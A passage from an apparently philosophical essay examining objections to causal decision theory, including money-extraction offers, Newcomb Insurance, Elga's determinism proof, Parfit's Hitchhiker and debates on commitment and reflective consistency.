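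Spohn represents such problems with decision graphs, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the one influences the other. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff, and no arrow connects them to each other. He thinks this omits the agent's decision, by which he means the whole state of belief, desire and intention that causes her act. A reflexive decision graph includes it, so that the agent represents her own deciding among the causes at work. Spohn's version of the graph has two routes from the decision to the money:

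decision → act → payoff

decision → prediction → payoff

If this graph is right, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to supply the million, so CDT favours deciding to take one box. In the toxin puzzle, you should decide before midnight to drink. Spohn thinks being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon you drink without further thought.

Spohn compares the familiar smoking case, in which CDT lets you smoke, with a variant in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route that doesn't involve smoking. In the variant it would be better not to have the desire, and a rational person would neither have it nor smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the variant.

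Ellery Eells drew a different graph, in which some earlier factor, perhaps the agent's character, causes both her decision and the prediction. In that case, an agent who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, and she should take both boxes. So whether she should take both boxes depends largely on whether the decision itself influences the predictor.

Spohn himself raises an obvious difficulty: in the usual story, the agent starts deliberating only when she is standing in front of the boxes, which is too late for her decision to influence the prediction. He suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along. Deliberation may reveal that commitment to her, just as you already believed that there were no polar bears in Africa before you ever considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

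It is especially weak for past-initiated problems. If the predictor studied the agent as a small child, the commitment could influence the prediction only if the child already had it. If deliberation only reveals an old commitment, a causal decision theorist will say it is too late to acquire a better one.

When she comes to act, the ordinary causal formula still ranks taking both boxes $1,000 higher, even if her early decision caused the million to be there. Spohn gets a different result by removing the decision from the graph and drawing an arrow from the act to the prediction. He explains that the arrow represents their common cause in the decision, not backward causation. An orthodox causal decision theorist won't count such an arrow, because the act still doesn't cause the prediction. Spohn concedes that he gives weight to an evidential relation, though only where the agent's own decision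 lies behind it. His argument about which intention to form before the scan is internal, but his argument for carrying out that intention needs this evidential element.

### An offer that loses money

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can say that they never had a chance to win the million. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) set out to find a case where CDT's followers lack this excuse because they could have kept their money.

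A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that she predicted he would take box 1 and that she predicted he would take box 2. Box 1 contains $3 unless she predicted that he would take it, so for him the probability that it contains money is 1 − p₁. For box 2 it is 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ can't both be above one half, at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least

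0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and declining has an expected utility of zero, so CDT tells him to buy. But whichever box he buys, it is 75% likely that the seller foresaw the purchase and left that box empty. On average, buyers get

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The buyer can work out beforehand that, as soon as he has paid, he will agree with the seller that his box is worth only 75 cents.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. They point out that sellers would have a motive to make such offers, whereas nobody has much reason to set up Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist may reply that nobody could predict her well enough, but the seller doesn't need to predict very accurately. A seller who is right 55% of the time can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer will then expect to gain at least 5 cents but will lose about 5 cents on average.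 People are at least this predictable in some games. By October 2020, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

It is less clear that the offer shows a fault by CDT's own standards. The 25-cent loss is the expected result given that the buyer has bought a particular box. When he was choosing, his causal estimate was a gain of at least 50 cents. Someone who says he should have gone by the expected loss is asking him to treat his purchase as evidence when weighing its outcomes, as EDT does.

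In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow gives causal decision theorists a way to resist such pressure. In his example, two boxes each contain $100 if someone predicted that you would take the left one, and $10 otherwise. Gallow attributes the temptation to take the left box to an illusion of control. Your choice affects what you should believe about the money, and you mistake this for an effect on the money. To counter the illusion, he uses a case like the earlier one of the silent friend. If you could see into the boxes while a friend chose, you would see the same amount in both and find it absurd for your friend to pay extra for the left one.

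We can apply the same test to the seller's offer. If you could see into the boxes, you would always see $3 in at least one of them, and you would hope that your friend bought a box with $3 in it rather than declined the offer. This supports the causal decision theorist's claim that one of the purchases would be better than no purchase. But it doesn't help the buyer find that purchase, and three times out of four he picks an empty box.

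### Changing one's mind while deliberating

So far the buyer has calculated U once and acted on the result. A more careful causal decision theorist would notice that his credences about the boxes ought to change as he makes up his mind. Gibbard and Harper's example of this is Death in Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting for you in Damascus or Aleppo, whichever he predicted you would go to. As you become more confident that you will go to Aleppo, you become more confident that Death is there, so Damascus looks better, and the reverse happens if you start leaning towards Damascus.

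In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco explains how Brian Skyrms's deliberational version of CDT handles such cases. The agent starts with some credence that she will perform each act and calculates U for each one. She raises her credence in the acts that look better than average and lowers it in those that look worse. She then revises her beliefs about the prediction to match, and repeats the process until nothing changes. In Death in Damascus, she ends up equally confident of going to either city. In Newcomb's problem, she becomes certain that she will take both boxes, since doing so looks $1,000 better at every step.

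Other causal decision theorists impose a related requirement, that a choice be ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest U once the agent is certain that she will perform it. Neither going to Damascus nor going to Aleppo is ratifiable. According to Fusco, James Joyce endorsed ratifiability in 2007 but in 2012 argued against it for unstable cases like this one. Frank Arntzenius's version of CDT recommends a state of credence and does not aim to recommend an act.

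These refinements don't clearly save the buyer. If he leans towards box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa, so in a symmetrical case he ends up equally confident of buying either. Each box is then still at least 50% likely to contain $3, so both still look better than declining. If he chooses by a coin toss that the seller can't predict, he does gain 50 cents on average. But if the seller can predict how he will break the tie, the buyer loses 25 cents on average, as before. On Arntzenius's version, the theory doesn't require him to buy an empty box, but he can follow it perfectly and still buy one.

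Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who can see whether the buyer tosses a coin, and who empties both boxes if the buyer does. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so CDT tells the buyer not to toss it. They do find that he could decline both boxes if he considered a range of credences about them, instead of having just one, and judged each purchase by the least favourable. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he would no longer be maximising expected utility with a single set of credences, which is a substantial change to the theory.

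Gallow accepts CDT's account of what acts achieve but thinks it mishandles unstable cases. He argues that a permission to do something shouldn't lapse just because somebody uses it. Although Gallow is sympathetic to CDT, his criticism rests on a principle about permission that isn't part of the formula for U.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

If the buyer also has an earlier choice to make, he loses money for certain rather than only in expectation. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that he can pay her $0.20 not to make the offer. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

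A causal decision theorist knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday unless he pays 20 cents to avoid it. He doesn't know which box he would buy, but he expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents. Yet he could have lost nothing by refusing to pay on Monday and refusing to buy on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this as a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss.

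The 25-cent figure no longer depends on an evidential standard. On Monday, Tuesday's purchase is a future event that the buyer can predict, like the weather, and its value under CDT is −$0.25. On Tuesday, the value of a purchase under CDT is $0.50 or more. Both of these conflicting values come from the causal formula.

A causal decision theorist can point out that disagreements of this kind are sometimes harmless. She thinks her own change of mind about one-boxing is reasonable, because the scan ends her influence over the prediction. Evidential decision theorists change their minds too. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, they will want to commit to one-boxing before they look, but will take both boxes once they have looked. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept these examples but think their own is worse. In their example, nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that changes what the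 buyer can influence or what he knows about the boxes. The prediction is already in the past on both days. He values the purchase differently only because on Tuesday it has become his present choice.

One remedy would be to follow on Tuesday whatever policy CDT would have chosen on Monday. Paying the $0.20 is then never the best policy, because refusing both offers is certain to cost less. But this doesn't help with the original offer, which has no earlier decision point. It also makes trivial events matter more than a causal decision theorist will find easy to believe. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen on Thursday, she takes one box. If she had faced no decision about the peppermint, she would have had no earlier decision to go back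 to, and she would take both boxes.

### Newcomb Insurance

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, uses a sequence of choices to attack the reasoning behind two-boxing. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the argument from Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) and replies to it. Two-boxers appeal to the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would have left you better off. Ahmed thinks that anyone who accepts this should accept the same principle for sequences of acts, and he gives an example, Newcomb Insurance, in which CDT violates it.

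The agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. She is almost certain that the prediction is right. Before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction is right. A bet that it is right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it is wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Choices | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
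|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When she comes to the bet, she will bet that the prediction is right, since she is almost sure it is. Knowing this, she can take one box or both, depending on what she thinks the predictor expected. But taking one box and betting "right" is worse in both columns than taking both boxes and betting "wrong", and taking both boxes and betting "right" is worse in both columns than taking one box and betting "wrong". So whatever she does, she knows of another sequence that would have left her $50 better off.

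This is about as internal as a criticism can be, because Ahmed uses the two-boxer's own way of comparing options. Choosing the dominated sequence also needn't leave her poor. If she takes one box and bets "right", she will almost certainly collect $125. The dominating sequence would give her $175 only if the predictor had wrongly expected her to take one box.

Schwarz replies that the principle about single acts is attractive because an agent should make the most of what she controls, and she never controls a whole sequence. When she chooses between the boxes, she should treat her later bet as she would treat somebody else's act. Similarly, two causal decision theorists who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma know that another pair of acts would have been better for both, but neither can bring it about alone. On this view, a sure loss over several choices doesn't show that any one of them was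 irrational. The same reply applies to the Monday payment. Given that the buyer will buy a box on Tuesday, paying $0.20 saves him 5 cents on average, and the payment is all he controls on Monday.

The comparison with other people is less convincing when an agent's desires stay the same and she learns nothing unexpected between her choices. Schwarz shares this doubt. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, he adds an option to toss a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. If the agent could settle both choices in advance, the only plan CDT would permit is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. If she chooses step by step, then under the version of CDT Schwarz prefers, she takes one box, bets "right" and expects $125. She can't rationally carry out the plan she would rationally have chosen, so this version of CDT is dynamically inconsistent. Schwarz explains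 that being able to settle both choices at once would be bad news for her, since it would make a full box less likely. The counterexample doesn't arise in a more permissive version of CDT that allows any ratifiable act.

In a comment on the post, Gallow describes a case that is harder to explain away. You choose one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next box in the cycle. A reliable predictor has left nothing in the box she predicted you would end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose you chose A and have credence x that you will keep it. Keeping it is worth 100x − 100 dollars, and paying to switch is worth 100x − 60. Switching therefore looks $40 better whatever x is, so you pay $60 for box B, which you could have chosen for nothing and which is empty if the predictor is right.

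Schwarz replied that you should be undecided at the start, or choose at random if you can, and that switching is wrong if the predictor can't foresee how you will resolve your indecision. If the predictor can foresee this, he agreed that CDT makes you switch, and he found the case "worrying". A causal decision theorist can still say that at the start you could not both choose B and make sure that you kept it. Her position is coherent, but it requires her to treat her own predictable behaviour a few minutes later as an obstacle to work around.

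### Betting on the laws of nature

Each of these cases depends on somebody predicting the agent or on a series of choices. Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022) contains a proof that needs neither. Elga thinks that people attracted to CDT are under pressure to accept two claims. The first is that if you are confident that some deterministic theory is true, and care only about speaking the truth, you must answer "yes" when somebody asks whether it is true. The second is that you must take two boxes when doing so is better whatever the facts outside your control. He proves that no theory can satisfy both claims if it evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it and then averaging the value of the outcomes, as CDT and EDT both do.

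Fusco sets out the proof with two bets. Suppose an agent is very confident in D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature. In the law bet, she wins a prize if she raises her hand and D is true, or if she keeps it down and D is false. It seems obvious that she should raise it. The past bet concerns H, the proposition that the world began in a state from which D predicts that she will raise her hand. She gets a large sum, m, if H is true, whatever she does, and a small extra sum, t, if she keeps her hand down. She can't influence how the world began, so this is a Newcomb problem, and according to CDT she should keep her hand down.

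If D and H are both true, she will raise her hand. If D is true and H is false, she will not. Two of the possibilities below therefore have probability zero, and letters stand for the rest:

| | D and H | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

In the law bet, raising her hand wins with probability a and keeping it down wins with probability d + f, so raising it is better only if a is greater than d + f. In the past bet, raising her hand is worth m × (a + b), and keeping it down is worth m × d + t. For keeping it down to be better however small t is compared with m, a + b can't be greater than d, so a can't be greater than d either. But the law bet requires a to be greater than d + f, so no probabilities satisfy both conditions.

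To get the law bet right, she must assume that D would still be true if she did something else. To get the past bet right, she must assume that the world would still have begun as it did. The two assumptions can't both be true under determinism, since the same laws and the same beginning would lead to the same act. Gallow, writing about other cases, proposes that when we suppose an act we should hold fixed everything causally independent of it. That is a natural rule for a causal decision theorist, but the laws and the remote past are both causally independent of whether anybody raises a hand, so the rule requires holding both fixed.

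Fusco replies on behalf of CDT that the agent need not use the same credences for the two bets. She gives the example of a woman in Hoboken who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus, and who starts out 75% confident that she will stay. In the first problem, a very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it was that she would go. Staying is initially worth about $7.50 to her and going about $3.75, so on Skyrms's account she becomes more and more confident of staying, and stays. In the second problem, the predictor has already paid her $20 if the prediction was that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is now $5 better whatever she believes, so she goes. She began with the same credences in both problems and ended with different ones. Elga's proof shows that no single set of credences can support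 both of the verdicts he wants, but Fusco argues that an agent may start from one set and reach both verdicts, because the prizes on offer change what she expects to do.

If somebody offers the agent both bets at once, she faces a new problem in which the prizes are added together. Keeping her hand down is then better whatever the facts only if t is larger than the prize in the law bet. Otherwise, CDT can recommend either act.

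Fusco is right that the causal formula must use credences that change during deliberation, but it is doubtful that this rescues the law bet. Suppose the agent has become almost certain that she will raise her hand and is 90% confident of D. She must then be at least 90% confident of H. If the beginning of the world would have been the same whatever she did, then D would very probably have been false had she kept her hand down, and keeping it down would have won the prize. By the causal formula, raising her hand looks no better than keeping it down. Fusco takes from Cian Dorr the question of whether the past or the laws would have been different, and thinks a deliberational account can leave it open. But the law bet pays according to whether D is true, so it is hard to see how the agent could work out the value of keeping her hand down without answering that question.

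Joyce's reply to Ahmed's earlier versions of the argument is more radical. As Fusco reports it, he holds that if D is true, the agent has no real decision, because one of her options is impossible. She should therefore consider only the cases in which D is false. In the past bet, this means she should two-box. In the law bet, however, it seems to mean she should keep her hand down, since that wins when D is false. She would then be betting against a theory she firmly believes, which amounts to answering "no" to Elga's first question.

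CDT's formula allows that answer. The requirement to bet on what one is confident of is an intuitive verdict from outside the formula, but causal decision theorists accept it as readily as anyone else. Elga, who is himself attracted to CDT, concludes that those who share this attraction must either give up one of the two verdicts or stop evaluating acts by supposing them.

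## Does it count against the theory that its followers would choose to become something else?

Under CDT, an agent who expects to meet a predictor should turn herself into a one-boxer if the predictor has not yet studied her. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) calls a way of deciding reflectively inconsistent if someone who uses it wishes she had a different one. He hopes causal decision theorists will at least accept as fact that their theory is reflectively inconsistent here.

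Causal decision theorists can more easily answer a charge of dynamic inconsistency. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want something different once he heard the Sirens. The causal decision theorist's wants never change, and she can repeat that only an early decision to take one box influences the predictor. But the charge of reflective inconsistency remains, because she would still pay to have a different decision procedure by the time she reaches the boxes.

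Evidential decision theorists face the same charge in a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. A computer randomly assigns each subject in a trial one of two sodas. One causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and those who drink it receive $1,000,000 after the trial. The other causes an unconscious desire for vanilla, and those who drink it receive nothing. Each subject then chooses an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. Once she has drunk the soda, an evidential decision theorist assigns chocolate a V of $900,000 and vanilla a V of $101,000, so she eats chocolate. But before drinking, she would commit to vanilla for the extra $1,000, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. A causal decision theorist prefers vanilla both before and after drinking.

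### Parfit's Hitchhiker

A less fanciful example comes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller's car has broken down in the desert, and she will die unless a passing driver takes her to the city. She has no money and can only promise to pay when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the promise, but he is good at telling whether people will keep their word, and he rescues only those he expects to pay. Suppose the fare is $1,000, the traveller counts dying as a loss of $1,000,000, and the driver judges people correctly 99% of the time. Suppose also that she cares only about her life and her money, so gratitude and honesty give her no reason to pay.

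| | Driver rescues her | Driver leaves her |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| She would refuse in the city | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

Someone who would pay can expect

0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

and someone who would refuse can expect

0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

While the driver is still deciding, turning herself into someone who pays has an expected benefit of $979,010, so CDT recommends that she do it if she can. Once she is safe at a cash machine in the city, paying would cost her $1,000 and get her nothing, so CDT recommends walking away. If she can't turn herself into someone who pays while she is still in the desert, the driver will probably notice and leave her there.

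Evidential decision theorists do no better. In Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't know whether the box is full, so taking only that box can still be evidence that it is. The traveller in the city already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying him isn't evidence of anything else she wants. An FDT agent does pay, because she supposes that the driver would have foreseen a refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares devote a section to the case in their argument for FDT.

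With these payoffs, it is better to be someone who pays if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, so he doesn't need extraordinary powers. He also doesn't need any views about rationality, because he just wants his $1,000 and has no use for passengers who won't pay.

### Theories that tell people to abandon them

Parfit did not think that such cases refute a theory. He was discussing the self-interest theory, on which each person should do whatever would be best for herself. He agreed that someone who never acts against her own interests may do worse than someone who sometimes does, and that the theory may therefore imply that she should change. If she changes and then pays the driver, the theory implies that her payment is irrational but that the change was rational. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, because he thought it could be rational to make oneself disposed to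 act irrationally.

He gave an example named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so begs him to shoot them, and the robber realises his threats are now useless. Taking the drug was an excellent decision, but that doesn't make it rational for the man to beg for his children's deaths.

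Parfit called a theory self-effacing if, by its own standards, people should stop believing it. He thought such a theory could still be true. If somebody offered you millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio, you might do well to acquire the belief, but Paris would still be in France. CDT isn't even self-effacing in the hitchhiker's case, because the traveller can go on believing it as long as she also has a habit of paying her debts that she can't break.

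Two-boxers make a similar point in their familiar reply about Newcomb's problem. If "irrationality will be richly rewarded", as Gibbard and Harper put it, it is no surprise that rational people want to become irrational.

Yudkowsky accepts that reflective inconsistency doesn't always show a fault. In his Alphabetical Box example, a superintelligent being offers a parent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B. The being will kill her daughter unless she picks the box that comes first in the alphabet, and picks it for that reason. It can watch her thoughts, so choosing A in order to save her daughter would fail. A parent who could edit her own mind would make herself follow the alphabetical rule, and Yudkowsky would think less of a theory that told her not to. He therefore counts reflective inconsistency as a fault only in problems where people who make the same choice get the same result, whatever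 their reasoning. Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker both meet this condition. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor fills the box for anyone who is going to take only that box.

This restriction also affects the robbery case. The robber cares only whether the man will open the safe, not why he refuses. A follower of FDT could say that a rational parent whom the robber could read accurately would refuse without needing a drug. She could agree that the man's ravings are irrational and still think that reason required him to refuse. So Parfit's example shows that an irrational act can come from a rational disposition, but it doesn't show that paying the driver is such an act.

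CDT can also recommend its own replacement when nobody is rewarding irrationality. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) discusses an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so CDT recommends taking each one, and she ends up with −9. If she could adopt a rule beforehand of taking only the first 100 pieces, CDT would recommend doing so.

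Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's trouble on her inability to bind herself, and don't think the case counts against the theory she follows. Meacham finds this unconvincing, because it shows only that Eve would be fine in a different situation, one where she could bind herself. In her actual situation, other decision rules would keep her out of trouble.

Meacham says that a theory ought, other things being equal, to rank the behaviour of its followers among the best ways of behaving. He makes exceptions for people who expect to forget things, to want different things later, or to fail to follow the theory. An alcoholic may rightly stay away from a bar even though going there and not drinking would be better. None of these exceptions applies to Eve or the traveller. Even so, Meacham treats a theory's failure to recommend itself as a reason to look for a better one, not as a refutation.

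CDT does recommend that the traveller change, and a causal decision theorist has to accept this. But she can reject the further premise that a correct theory of rational action would never recommend such a change. That premise is not part of CDT, and Parfit's examples give her good grounds for rejecting it. So the criticism starts from something CDT implies, but it seems to need a standard from outside CDT to become an objection.

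### When a good plan justifies the act

Some philosophers have changed the theory of rational action so that someone who was right to become a payer is also right to pay. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier applied the expected utility test to dispositions instead of acts. He counts a disposition as rational if no other would give the person more expected utility, and an act as rational if it expresses such a disposition. The traveller does best with a disposition to keep such promises, so on his account it is rational for her to pay.

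Gauthier's rule can justify pointless destruction. Suppose a householder faces a 10% chance of a burglary that would cost her $20,000. If she becomes disposed to burn down her own house, worth $500,000, whenever a burglar breaks in, and tells everyone about it, the chance falls to 0.1%. Her expected loss falls from $2,000 to $520. Then a burglar who hasn't heard about this breaks in. According to the rule, it is now rational for her to burn the house down.

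In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed a rule that avoids this result. Under this rule, a person should carry out a plan only if adopting it and carrying it out leaves her better off than never having adopted it. The traveller should still pay, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being left in the desert with no promise to offer. The householder should not burn her house down, because she would be worse off than if she had never made the threat.

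Edward McClennen was concerned with what people spend on controlling their own later behaviour. Yudkowsky describes one of his examples, a game in which Row moves first and Column second. If both cooperate, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. But if Row cooperates, Column can get 4 by taking advantage, which leaves Row with 1. Row foresees this and plays safe, so both get 2. Column could pay for a device that prevents him from taking advantage, and end up with perhaps 2.8. McClennen thinks it better to be a resolute chooser, who adopts the best plan and sticks to it. If Row can tell that Column is resolute, Column gets the full 3. Similarly, a resolute traveller pays in the city because that was her plan, without having to spend anything on forcing herself.

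Meacham's rule doesn't require the agent to have made a promise or a plan. He considers complete strategies, each of which specifies what to do in every decision problem she might face. He scores each strategy, S, by the credences and utilities she started out with:

C(S) = Σ P₀(w : S) · u₀(w)

Here w is a way the world might turn out, and u₀(w) is the utility she initially gave it. In the causal version of the rule, P₀(w : S) is roughly her initial credence that w would come about if she followed S. In the evidential version, it is her initial credence in w conditional on her following S. She should do whatever the highest-scoring strategy prescribes for her current problem. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the beginning if she could have. Meacham called this committal decision theory in 2009 and cohesive decision theory in the version he published the next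 year.

A natural objection is that she should act on what she believes now, not on what she believed at the start. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) makes a similar complaint about FDT. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since learned that you prefer hummus. By your old beliefs, avocado was the better choice, but you should obviously order hummus. Abram Demski, who defends theories like FDT, replied that the best policy by your old beliefs was to order whichever you turned out to like. Meacham likewise points out that, under his own rule, a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief, so what the agent has learned still affects what she does.

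It is harder to explain why the benefits of binding oneself should matter to someone who isn't bound. According to Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, people who have bound themselves to take one box don't decide to take it. They have turned their later selves into machines that carry out the plan without deliberating. Binding themselves may have been wise, but that doesn't show what someone should choose if she reaches the boxes unbound. Similarly, if the traveller in the city is still wondering whether to pay, she has not bound herself. Her rescue depended on what the driver saw in the desert, and she won't lose it by keeping her money.

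McClennen would answer that an agent who can stick to a plan doesn't need a machine. That is a good reason to want the ability, and people seem to have it to some extent. But if the agent asks why she should use it now, the only answer is that it was a good ability to have when the driver was looking at her.

Schwarz also doubts that we know which dispositions are worth having. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has predicted what you would do in the ordinary Newcomb problem. She has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expects you to take two boxes there, and nothing if she expects you to take one. Everyone should take both of the demon's boxes, but people who would one-box in the ordinary problem get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky's restriction excludes this case, since people who make the same choice get different amounts. Schwarz thinks it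 is no more unfair than Newcomb's original problem, where the predictor also rewards people for a disposition.

A reader replied to Schwarz that people constantly reward trustworthiness and that demons who punish it are rare. This is a sensible reason for the traveller to become someone who keeps promises. But the reason depends on what other people happen to be like, and a causal decision theorist can accept it without changing her view of what to do in the city.

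### Acts, people and machines

MacAskill thinks defenders of FDT have confused the question of which acts are right with the question of which way of making decisions is best to have. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing out her queen too early. Likewise, a theory could give the correct standard for judging acts without being a good moment-to-moment guide.

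MacAskill proposes a "global" version of CDT, which uses expected utility to assess acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate. On this view, the right act for the traveller in the city is to keep her money, but the right sort of person for her to be in the desert is one who will pay. If she pays, he would say that she acts irrationally from a rational disposition, which is close to Parfit's position.

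Global CDT explains why two-boxers can sincerely admire people who keep promises and refuse blackmail. It also implies that the traveller cannot get everything right, since with the right character she will perform the wrong act. MacAskill is content with that, and it is not contradictory. But global CDT recommends the same act to the traveller at the cash machine as ordinary CDT does.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, also thinks that part of the dispute comes from people asking different questions. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, an interview transcript, he regards much of the disagreement about updateless theories as semantic. These theories tell an agent to choose as she would have committed herself to choose before learning certain facts about her situation. People who build AI systems want to know how a machine should make decisions, and he thinks a causal decision theorist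 would agree that a machine should not use CDT, because building one that did would have bad effects. Philosophers are asking which acts are right, and they use the word "right" differently. Christiano does not say the same about the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning, about which he thinks most people are uncertain.

He also mentions a possible disagreement about the facts. Someone who seems to be standing at the cash machine might exist only in the driver's imagination, as the driver works out what his passenger will do. This is the earlier argument about simulations, and it could give her a reason to pay without changing her decision theory.

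Asking what to build doesn't have to favour FDT either. MacAskill points out that the best decision procedure depends on the world the agent will live in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, parents would want their children to follow almost anything else. The best procedure for humans would probably also consist largely of rules of thumb, since no human brain could calculate expected utilities at every moment.

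A July 2026 proposal called commitment theory makes the separation explicit. On this proposal, decision theory is about which choices are rational, while commitment theory is about how to make your future self choose differently when that would be useful. Its central recommendation is to commit yourself now to whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. Someone who managed this would act much as FDT recommends, without needing to believe that she could affect the past or that paying the driver was rational.

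According to the proposal, this commitment is good almost by definition. By CDT's standard, the only good part is the part that could influence later predictions, which excludes any prediction based on a scan made before the commitment. The proposal's defence is that hardly anybody has studied people closely enough before they committed for this to matter. That may well be true, but then commitment theory avoids past-initiated problems by assuming that we won't meet them.

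### What they still disagree about

If everyone keeps these questions apart, they will agree that the traveller should become a payer while the driver is looking at her, that payers are more likely to reach the city, and that paying once she is there will make her $1,000 poorer. The only remaining disagreement can seem to be about whom to call "rational".

But a traveller who has not bound herself, and who accepts all of this, still has to pay or walk away. MacAskill defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, on which someone who is certain what each option will bring her should take the best one. She should walk away under this principle but pay under Meacham's rule. Since the two conflict over what the same person should do at the same moment, the dispute is about what to do as well as about words.

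The disagreement goes further in a past-initiated problem. Suppose the driver relies on a study of the traveller from before she could change herself. By CDT's standard, she then gains nothing by becoming a payer, so global CDT no longer recommends being a payer alongside the act of refusing. She may wish she had been a payer from birth, and that wish would still make her reflectively inconsistent by Yudkowsky's definition. But she could wish for this the way people wish for richer parents, without thinking she ought to do anything about it now. Meacham's rule doesn't settle the matter either. If the study came before the traveller had any credences, she should pay according to the evidential version of the rule but refuse according to the causal version, because nothing she could have bound herself to do would have influenced the study.

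Christiano's agreement about what to build holds only when the builder can still influence the prediction. The programmer in Retro Blackmail could protect her system because the researcher was going to read her code. Suppose instead that a predictor studied the programmer as a small child, worked out what program she would one day write for Newcomb's problem, and filled the opaque box or left it empty before she wrote any code. If she follows CDT, she will reason that her code can't affect what is in the box, and she will write a program that takes both boxes. If she follows EDT or FDT, she will write one that takes only the opaque box.

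## Does it count against the theory that its followers end up poorer?

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000,000, and two-boxers with $1,000. One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wealth looks like a promising outside standard because the causal decision theorist wants it too, whatever she thinks about rational choice.

The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave a version of the argument in 2012. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets it out roughly like this:

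1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. But "one-boxing does better" could mean that one-boxers have more money on average than two-boxers, or that a particular person would have more money if she took one box. The causal decision theorist accepts the first claim, as everyone does, and denies the second.

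A critic could add the premise that an option is rational only if it has the highest expected return. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells objects that this assumes what the critic wants to prove, because the expected return here is just V, the quantity EDT maximises. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and supposedly the best explanation is that they choose rationally.

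### Blue eyes and full boxes

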